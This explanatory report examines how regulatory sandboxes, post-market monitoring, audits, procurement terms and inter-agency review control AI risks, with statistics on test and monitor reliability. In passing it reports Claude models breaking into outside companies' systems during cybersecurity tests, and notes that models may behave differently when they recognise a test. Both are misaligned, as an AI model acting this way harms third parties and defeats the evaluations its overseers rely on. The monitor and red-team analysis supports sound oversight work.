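# How well sandboxes, audits after release, procurement terms and inter-agency review control AI risks

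## What are the four controls and when do they act?

An after-the-fact control applies to an AI system that somebody has already built, unlike a rule on what anyone may build, such as a ban on a certain kind of system. Governments and buyers commonly use four after-the-fact controls: supervised or isolated testing, monitoring and audits, conditions in purchase contracts, and joint review by several government agencies. The "fact" is the building of the system, not its release. Much of the testing and some of the agency review happen before the public uses the system.

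A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some relief from penalties or rules. Utah, for example, relaxed certain professional rules for Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the company's AI to process renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medications that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but not to issue new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician initially reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. Later, if the company meets agreed benchmarks and the office approves, the AI may send renewals to the pharmacist directly.

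Post-market monitoring is the continuing collection and analysis of data on how a system behaves after its release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives an example: some companies that offer AI applications scan conversations for signs of state-backed hackers and close the hackers' accounts. An audit is more of a single event, in which someone who did not build the system examines it, or its developer, against stated criteria. Utah's AI office, for instance, must by law audit each company while its agreement runs, and it checks the key figures in the company's monthly reports.

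Procurement terms are the conditions a buyer writes into a contract for an AI system, and the remedies for breaking them. For example, a city buying software to sort housing benefit applications might require the seller to report errors within ten days, and withhold payment if it fails to. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has similar clauses, although it is not a procurement contract because Utah was not buying anything from Doctronic. It requires the company to send the state monthly reports and to hold the office and the licensing division harmless from claims that arise from its work.

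In an inter-agency review, several government bodies assess an AI system and share either information or the decision itself. A recent example is the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, based on the model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". These partners are organisations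 that get the model before the public does, so the review can come two steps before general release.

### Two things called a sandbox

Engineers had their own meaning for "sandbox", and the two meanings cause a fair amount of confusion.

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where the United Kingdom launched the first one in 2015. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a law or a regulator usually sets up the programme, firms apply to join, and the trial lasts between three months and two years. The supervising body often writes up the lessons. The benefits to firms vary. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, a participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to third parties. Utah similarly offers relief from the state's own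 administrative enforcement, but patients can still sue.

The engineers' sandbox is a computer system, isolated from the outside world, in which people test a model by running it and observing what it does. A developer might build a replica of a company's network, with invented employees and fake bank accounts, and watch what the model does when someone asks it to fix a fault. This kind of sandbox need not involve a regulator. Technical measures, such as blocking every route to the internet, keep the system isolated.

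A mistake inside a test environment, which is software, harms nobody as long as the barriers hold. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, and a mistake there can harm someone immediately because the trial may involve real people, such as Doctronic's patients, who were asking for real medicine.

*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, by Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), describes building a shared platform for AI trials in Finland. The software had access controls, approval steps and audit logs. They concluded that these did not make it a regulatory sandbox in the EU's sense, which requires supervision by a competent authority and a formally agreed plan. It is also not a sealed test environment, because it passes requests to outside AI services.

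A regulatory sandbox can include a technical one. Doctronic's agreement with Utah, for example, requires the company to keep its testing environments separate from the systems that serve patients. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox is harder to classify because, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, a government body runs the programme but the participants develop common technical tests.

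### From the model to the person it affects

A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. The work often passes through at least three organisations. One company trains a general-purpose model. A second, the system developer, turns it into a product by adding instructions, data and connections to other software. A hospital, bank or ministry then deploys the product on its patients, customers or citizens.

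The EU AI Act's *Article 3* gives these roles slightly different names. A "provider" develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "downstream provider" builds a system around an AI model, whether its own or another company's. A "deployer" is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can hold several roles, as Doctronic does by supplying its renewal tool and running the service that uses it.

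The chain matters because no single party sees all of it. Stein and Dunlop distinguished three kinds of information: who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm results. A company that hosts a model can know which firms build on it, and a firm that runs an application can see how people use it. The harm may fall on someone further along the chain, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter's software who may not know that AI was involved.

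Each control also applies to a particular link in the supply chain. The 2026 executive order covers companies that develop frontier models, but not the hospitals that use them. A purchase contract binds the seller who signed it. Its duties extend to the developer of the seller's model only if the seller must pass them on to its own suppliers, which contract lawyers call flow-down.

### The controls over a system's life

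The table gives the usual order of events. Real systems skip stages and return to earlier ones.

| Stage | What happens | Controls that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Built | A developer trains a model or assembles a system | Few, though an EU regulatory sandbox can already admit the system |
| Tested | The developer or outside testers try it out | Test environment, regulatory sandbox |
| Reviewed | Government bodies examine it | Inter-agency review |
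| Bought | A buyer signs a contract | Procurement terms |
| Released | People start to use or depend on it | Post-market monitoring, audits, duties under the contract |
| Updated | The developer changes it | New tests, monitoring, contract terms on changes |
| Retired | Someone takes it out of use | Recall or withdrawal, final reports, exit terms in the contract |

A test environment, an EU regulatory sandbox and the White House's review all come before the public gets the system. They still count as after-the-fact controls because they act on a particular system that exists and don't set rules for what everyone else may build.

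Firms can bring a system into an EU sandbox while they are still developing and training it, and developers can approach the US government about a model "under development", so "finished" here means something like "far enough along to examine".

Utah's sandbox acts later than Europe's. Under the EU AI Act, a system enters the sandbox before it goes on the market, although the sandbox can include supervised tests with real people. (Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.) Utah's sandbox is a small-scale release in which Doctronic was already serving patients under state observation, so the trial overlapped with what would elsewhere count as post-market monitoring.

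AI products change often, but a test result applies only to the version tested. European law calls a change after release a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in its first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rules of a trial can change too. Doctronic could originally seek to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah later required 250 within each group of medications, and two drugs came off the approved list.

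The EU AI Act distinguishes between recalling and withdrawing a system at the end of its life. A recall gets the system back from deployers or disables it, while a withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching anyone new.

### Finding a fault and stopping it

Detecting a risk means learning of a fault or a danger. Limiting a risk means making the harm less likely, smaller or shorter. One often leads to the other, but a control can do either alone.

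Doctronic's monthly reports are for detection. They reach the state after the renewals have happened, so they cannot undo doses already taken. The ban on controlled substances is a limit, and it works even if nobody notices an error. The physician's check in the first phase serves both purposes, because the physician who spots a bad renewal can also refuse it. A monitor, by contrast, may find a fault months late and leave the response to someone else.

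That someone needs the power to act, and the holder of that power differs from control to control.

The regulator can normally stop a trial in a regulatory sandbox. European authorities can suspend one, temporarily or permanently, if they find a significant risk that cannot be effectively reduced. In Utah, either the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or the company can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again. The state's licensing division must sign before a trial can start, but the agreement's termination clause names only the office and the company.

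Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot on 20 April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is dated the next day. The board said that the state should have consulted it, but the decision rested with the department, which declined to end the pilot, as reported in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

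Whoever runs a test environment, usually the developer, can switch it off. That ends the test, but preventing a release takes a separate decision by the company or an order from a regulator.

After release, the company that runs the system can close accounts, restore an older version or shut the service down. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can also take measures. An auditor ordinarily has no such power, so the effect of an audit depends on who receives the findings and what they are allowed to do. Under procurement terms, the buyer can end the contract and stop its own use, but the seller's other customers can keep using the system.

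The White House's review gives the government no power to stop a release. Agencies can examine a model and warn its developer, who then decides whether to release it. The order expressly bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In Utah's joint review, by contrast, the licensing division can keep a trial from starting by refusing to sign.

### What makes a system an agent

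An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, such as running code or sending payments, without a person approving each one. By contrast, a credit-scoring system or a chatbot that only answers questions produces information, which a person can still ignore. An agent asked to arrange a business trip may search for flights, log in to an account, pay, and write to the hotel. These steps have effects outside the conversation, and the agent chooses each one based on the result of the last.

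Article 3 of the EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but its definition of an AI system is wide enough to include agents, as it covers "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that include decisions as well as predictions. In November 2026, Utah's AI office published a more specific draft law for medicine, with three classes of clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarised. An "assistive" system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and nothing clinical happens until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system can make a diagnosis, give treatment or write a prescription without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges the system's output for that particular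 patient before the patient receives it.

These classes concern medicine, not agents in general, but they are useful here because they depend on when a person decides rather than on how sophisticated the software is. Doctronic's tool could move from one class to another with no change to its code. It in effect makes recommendations while a physician reviews each renewal, but it acts once it can send renewals to the pharmacist itself. Even then it would be a limited agent, confined to one kind of action and a fixed list of drugs. A coding agent with access to a company's servers has far more room to choose its own steps.

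Some regulators have begun to address AI agents specifically. In July 2025 Singapore announced a Global AI Assurance Sandbox that covers agents, along with risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI will read. A control can check a scoring system's output before anyone makes a decision based on it. An agent's work allows no such check at each step, so limiting the harm requires restricting in advance what the agent can access, or being able to stop it while it is working.

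## How can we tell whether a control works?

A control can fail in several ways, and each has to be measured separately. It may not cover the faulty system at all, it may cover the system but miss the fault, it may detect the fault months late, or it may detect the fault in time when nobody is able to stop the system.

Coverage is the share of relevant systems, actions or records that a control examines. Sensitivity is the share of real faults in the examined cases that the control flags. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of all faults that the control finds. For example, an auditor who reads 10% of a company's logs and spots 90% of the faults in them has found about 9% of all the faults, if the unread logs are similar to the ones read.

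The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a control flags by mistake. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, pairs it with the miss rate, which is one minus the sensitivity. A monitor can avoid all misses by flagging every case, or all false alarms by flagging none, so each rate means little without the other.

Detection lag is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. If an agent sends 1,000 payments a day and gets one in 500 wrong, a lag of 30 days means 60 wrong payments.

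Gaps in a search's coverage can increase the lag before a failure is found. On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. The search had overlooked one set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in there, about seven months after it happened in January.

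Power to act is harder to measure, but the share of findings that lead to a repair or a shutdown, and the time this takes, are close proxies. A control with excellent sensitivity may have no power to act if its findings go to someone who can only give advice.

All of these describe the control itself. A government or buyer ultimately wants to know its effect, which is the harm that occurs with the control compared with what would have occurred without it.

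### Activity is not safety

Agencies and companies can easily count the audits they completed or the firms they admitted to a sandbox, but these counts measure activity rather than whether the control works. A regulator that goes from 50 audits a year to 100 may have caught twice as many faults, or it may have audited another 50 systems without faults. Counting the faults found is not much better, because the number rises both when systems get worse and when inspectors improve at finding faults.

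Research on workplace safety, for example, has measured the effect of inspections, which the number of inspections alone could not show. California's safety regulator picks some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress.

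### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs a system 10,000 times and sees no failure. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be too low to show up in 10,000 runs. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. More generally, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

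An upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate still allows up to 300 failures a day if the system runs a million times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the failure rate in tests by the number of queries to estimate expected incidents. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of "failure", from harmful answers only to a broad one that includes gibberish, because the result depends on the definition.

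The rule also applies to small trials. If physicians found no errors in the 250 renewals that Utah requires for each group of Doctronic's medications, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as 1.2%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a faulty model would pass a red-team test, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get through a 520-prompt test without giving one 59% of the time. At once in 10,000, it would pass 95% of the time. For a fault that appears once in 100 prompts, a 299-prompt test is enough to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%. Tests of ordinary size are therefore good evidence about common faults but very weak evidence about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes that people worry about.

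These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but test prompts often aren't. A tester may write one dangerous request and then rephrase it 24 times. Kaur estimates that with groups of 25 related prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a test provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The 10,000 runs above would then count as roughly 2,900, and the upper bound would rise from 300 failures a day to about 1,000.

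They also make the much bigger assumption that the tests resemble real use. If a developer tests a benefits chatbot only in English and it fails only in Spanish, even a large number of clean English runs can't put an upper bound on how often it fails for Spanish speakers. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The assumption also fails if a model recognises a test and behaves differently.

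### Right once and right every time

Running each test question only once can hide a good deal of unreliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how much. They wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and three close variants of each, for 544 prompts in all. They ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, then estimated how often a model would get a task and its variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

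The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

The drop would be even steeper if errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, would then get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes clustered on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Running each prompt once will expose a constant failure but will usually miss one that occurs one time in six.

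These percentages do not carry over directly to everyday use. The exam includes only prompts that at least one model had failed, so it is harder than a random sample of simple questions. Even people, working without tools, got only 90.8% of the original prompts right. The exam also doesn't test agents. An agent often has to get a series of steps right, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would complete a 20-step task only about two-thirds of the time.

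### When most alarms are false

Rare faults also make monitoring difficult. If 10 runs in a million contain real faults, a monitor with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | about 10 | about 0 | 10 |
| No fault | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

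The monitor catches nearly every fault, but only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking all the alarms from the million runs takes over 800 hours. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms in a row may start to dismiss alarms without checking them, and real faults could then get through despite the monitor's 99% accuracy.

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common the fault is as well as on how good the monitor is. This is known as the base-rate problem. Published tests of monitors tend to hide it because they contain far more faults than real use would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of software that checks an agent's actions for signs of an attack or other abnormal behaviour. Attacks or anomalies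 made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

They then ran their own tests of detectors at more plausible attack rates. One detector ranked a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen clean one 88% of the time, which is a respectable score. But when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example. In test data where 87% of an agent's runs had failed, at least 97% of a detector's flags were correct. At a 10% false-alarm rate, only 25% of the same detector's flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

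A stricter threshold cuts false alarms but misses more faults, so the usual remedy is to check the alarms again. If a second monitor with the same error rates reviewed the 10,000 alarms in the table, about 100 false ones would remain beside nearly all the real ones, and one alarm in 11 would be genuine. This holds only if the two monitors make different mistakes, rather than missing the same faults. Anthropic used two checks when it widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A cheap scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

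A monitor's sensitivity also depends on the data used to test it. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another, and none did better than chance. One type of detector was nearly perfect when they trained and tested it within the second collection. Buyers should therefore ask which agents, tools and attacks were used to measure a monitor's sensitivity.

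### Comparing with no control

California could measure the effect of its inspections because it chose workplaces at random and because workers file injury claims whether or not an inspector visits. AI controls are rarely assigned at random, and the harms they target are rarely recorded independently of the control. A developer normally switches a safeguard on for all its users at once, and withholding it from half of them would be hard to defend if the harm were serious. Firms apply to join a regulatory sandbox, so participants already differ from other firms before the trial begins.

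The only record of harm often comes from the control itself. A hospital that monitors its AI system closely may report more incidents than one that doesn't, simply because it detects more of them.

Even a proper experiment is difficult when harm is rare. Suppose a fault harms someone once in 100,000 runs and a control cuts that rate in half. A trial with a million runs on each side would average 10 harms without the control and 5 with it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

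When some places pass a law before others, researchers can sometimes compare them to see whether the law works. Twenty-six US states enacted laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive or harmful AI-generated content in elections or require campaigns to label it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Overall, candidates in states with such laws did not produce measurably less AI-generated content than candidates elsewhere, though in federal races they produced modestly less.

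This doesn't prove that the laws failed. They mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, while the study counted all the AI-generated content its software could detect, so a campaign could obey the law without changing the amount the study measured. States that pass such laws may also differ from those that don't. Still, the study's design is a better test than counting laws, and it could work for AI audits or incident reporting if some states require them earlier than others.

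When two auditors examine the same system separately, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many faults both missed. If one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the second auditor found half of the first auditor's 20. This suggests that the second auditor catches about half of all faults, so the total would be about 30. Together the two found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for everybody to find.

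The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant faults and see what share the control catches. Kaur recommends a version of this for model testing, called a positive control, in which testers try their method on a model they already know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. Planting only a few faults gives an imprecise estimate. An auditor who finds 18 out of 20 has an apparent sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

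Testers need to try a test on safe models as well as dangerous ones. If it fails 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If it fails 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

Evaluators can test a control on past incidents instead of planted faults. Anthropic replayed its first three break-ins against its current safeguards and found that the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as its coding tool would have stopped two. Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the test can overstate how well a safeguard works if developers have improved it since the incident. Planted faults have a similar weakness, since people can only plant the kinds they have already thought of.

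## Do regulatory sandboxes reduce risk?

A regulatory sandbox could reduce risk in two ways. The supervisor might catch a fault while only a few people are exposed to it, or might learn something from the trial that leads to better rules for everyone else. Both are plausible, but regulators have run sandboxes for ten years, and most of the evidence so far is about whether they help the companies that take part.

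### How a trial works under the EU AI Act

Articles 57 to 59 of the EU AI Act govern sandboxes, and Articles 60 and 61 govern tests on real people outside sandboxes. The EU amended several of these articles in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change in the text.

A company developing an AI system applies to a national authority to join a sandbox, alone or together with a future deployer such as a hospital. The European Commission has to write the detailed entry rules within limits set by Article 58. Sandboxes must be open to any applicant that meets published criteria, authorities must answer within three months, and small and medium-sized firms normally pay nothing. The Commission's draft gives those firms priority and lets authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission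 closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. In April 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* noted that the Commission had not yet adopted any such rules.

The company and the authority then agree a sandbox plan setting out the trial's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. For software that ranks job applicants, the plan might limit the trial to past applications, require a comparison of men's and women's scores, and end the trial if the gap exceeds a set size. The Act requires "appropriate safeguards" but sets no minimum number of cases or error limit, so how much a trial can reveal depends largely on what the two sides negotiate.

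During the trial, the authority helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the measures against them work. Data protection regulators must take part if the system processes personal data. If the authority suspends a trial because a significant risk can't be reduced, it must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit.

Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. The data must stay in an isolated environment, and processing it may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. These conditions protect patients, but they also mean that such a trial can only check a diagnostic tool against patient records and can't show what happens when a tired doctor relies on it.

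The relief from fines for companies that act in good faith extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. The authorities can still order corrections, and the company remains liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports a criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining. But the liability is one of the more useful parts of the scheme for reducing risk, because it gives the company a reason to fix faults that the supervisor hasn't noticed. Its weakness is that an injured person must find out that an AI system caused the harm and then prove it.

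At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it gives the company written proof of the activities the company successfully carried out. The company may show these documents to market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. Both must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. Neither document is a certificate, and the system still has to meet the Act's requirements.

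The Act lets the company decide whether to use the exit report as evidence, so a company with an unflattering report can leave it out of its file. The report can be published only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. Each authority must publish an annual report, or extracts from it, and the full version must cover incidents and lessons learnt. An outsider may therefore learn that a sandbox had two incidents without learning which products caused them.

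### Tests on real people

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates most closely, such as software for recruitment or medical devices. The company must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and wait for approval, but the plan is approved automatically if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise. A test could therefore go ahead without anyone at an overloaded authority having read the plan.

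A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent beforehand, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved. Inspectors can visit unannounced, and the company must report serious incidents and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the risk immediately.

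People must also be able to reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. A recruiter can easily discard a ranking of job applicants. An agent that sends payments or deletes files would meet this condition only if somebody could undo those actions, which rules out many of the tasks companies want agents for.

The 2026 amendments extended these tests to AI in more kinds of products, including medical devices. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A new Article 60a also lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. It keeps most of the conditions, including those on consent and liability, but drops the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible. The omission makes some sense because a braking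 decision can't be reversed, but it means the requirement doesn't cover some of the systems whose mistakes are most likely to kill someone.

Inside a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on the terms and safeguards of each real-world test. This allows closer supervision than Article 60 provides, if the authority has the staff for it.

### The deadlines after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both the national sandboxes and the rules companies would prepare for in them. The dates below come from that regulation, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

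| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working AI sandbox, its own or a shared one |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, begin to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin to apply |

Relief from fines gives a company little benefit before the rules apply to it. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a recruitment software company will have four months in the sandbox before the high-risk rules apply.

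Companies will have many questions in those four months, because the Act relies on technical standards to make its broad requirements specific. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are published, each sandbox authority will have to interpret requirements such as "accuracy" for itself. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that authorities may have unequal resources and that companies might choose the less strict sandboxes. Article 58 could encourage this, because it calls for participation in any sandbox to have the same legal effects across the Union.

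The amendments also allow, but do not require, the AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level, mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### What the UK fintech study measured

The best-known evidence comes from the sandbox of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which admits financial technology companies (fintechs) in groups. Each company gets a case officer, tests its product on a limited number of customers for about six months, and submits a final report.

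*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the first five groups of companies that entered the FCA's sandbox, between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of the 375 companies that applied. After removing large firms and those with incomplete data, the researchers had 56 left for their main analysis.

Because participants differ from other companies before they enter, the researchers compared companies that had just entered with companies that would enter later, before and after the first group's entry. This removes much of the bias if acceptance depends on quality but the exact entry date doesn't. The researchers found few differences between the groups in age, location or revenue status, which supports this assumption.

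Companies raised about 15% more capital over the two years after entering a sandbox, or roughly $700,000 at the size of an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret. Companies raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the 15% figure depends partly on the units used to measure capital.

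Another comparison matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that had never entered. The increase in capital was almost the same, at 15.1%. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating, compared with 60% of the others. The survival result is weaker evidence than the capital result. The matching used age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender, but not product quality. The FCA had picked companies partly for having a new product and a well-developed testing plan, so some of the 15-point gap could exist because it chose companies that were already more likely to survive.

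The study has no data on how many customers lost money, complained, or bought something unsuitable, and the researchers wrote that it was too early to measure effects on consumers. Firms' survival and funding are poor substitutes for such data, because a lender can survive for years by charging fees that its customers don't understand, and more capital would let it reach more customers. A sandbox that stopped a dangerous product might even lower the survival rate.

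Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reported positive externalities, or benefits beyond the participants. That would make the sandbox better industrial policy than the first study alone suggests. But they too studied the fintech industry, and a healthier industry is not necessarily safer for its customers.

### Allen's critique, and what regulators learn

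The law professor Hilary Allen argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that this gap in the evidence should worry governments that plan AI sandboxes. A sandbox typically relaxes rules that protect the public, usually on the grounds that the public gets useful innovation and better regulation in return. Allen finds little evidence of either, and the funding studies show a benefit only to the companies.

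The main reply is that regulators learn from sandboxes. Supporters cited by The Regulatory Review say that a regulator can watch an AI system in operation, see where the risks appear, and adjust the requirements, instead of writing rules in the abstract. Companies in turn learn what the rules mean. Cornelli and colleagues found some support for this second claim. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less capital from entering the sandbox, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from the FCA's advice.

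That finding also supports Allen's argument that regulators can give advice without suspending any rules. Many already run "innovation offices" that answer companies' questions. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox requires. A regulator with, say, ten skilled staff has to consider whether they would prevent more harm by guiding five companies that volunteer for a sandbox or by inspecting fifty whose products are already on the market.

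Some things are hard to learn without real users, though. An office that answers questions can't find out how often patients give an AI system a wrong list of their medicines, but a regulator can run a live trial with the ordinary protections in place. Utah's trial with Doctronic begins this way, so the state can count how often the reviewing physician disagrees with the AI before letting it act alone. The need to learn therefore justifies a trial more easily than it justifies removing a safeguard during one.

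Allen's most telling example comes from Canada, where securities regulators put cryptocurrency trading platforms in sandboxes. The legal scholar Douglas Sarro, whose research Allen summarises, found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. They also kept using the sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left. Close contact with new companies had not taught these regulators to anticipate new risks. Sarro's study covers one country and one unusually troubled industry, but unlike the funding studies, it directly examines what regulators learn from sandboxes.

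Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is out of date. Allen argues that the technology may not be useful enough to deserve special treatment, citing chatbots that miscounted letters or recommended glue on pizza. The argument about missing evidence doesn't depend on that claim. As AI systems become more capable, the public could gain more from a good trial and lose more from a bad one.

### What AI sandboxes have produced so far

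Europe has little experience with AI sandboxes. When the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline, only one of the 27 member states had a working one, according to The Regulatory Review. Spain had started early with a pilot in which companies try out the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems before they become binding. Such a pilot can show which requirements companies misunderstand, but finding out whether meeting them prevents harm takes a period of ordinary use afterwards.

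The FCA's AI Live Testing, which opened in 2025, is for financial firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with real customers. The regulator discusses the tests and safeguards with each firm, but its normal rules still apply. This is close to the alternative that Allen prefers, guidance without relief from the rules. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets approved companies test systems for up to 36 months, during which the state does not enforce the rules it has waived.

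The British and Texan schemes differ widely in the relief they offer, so comparing them could eventually help show whether relief adds anything. Participant numbers alone wouldn't be enough. The comparison would also need to count the faults each trial uncovered, the products companies changed or abandoned as a result, and the complaints made after the trial ended.

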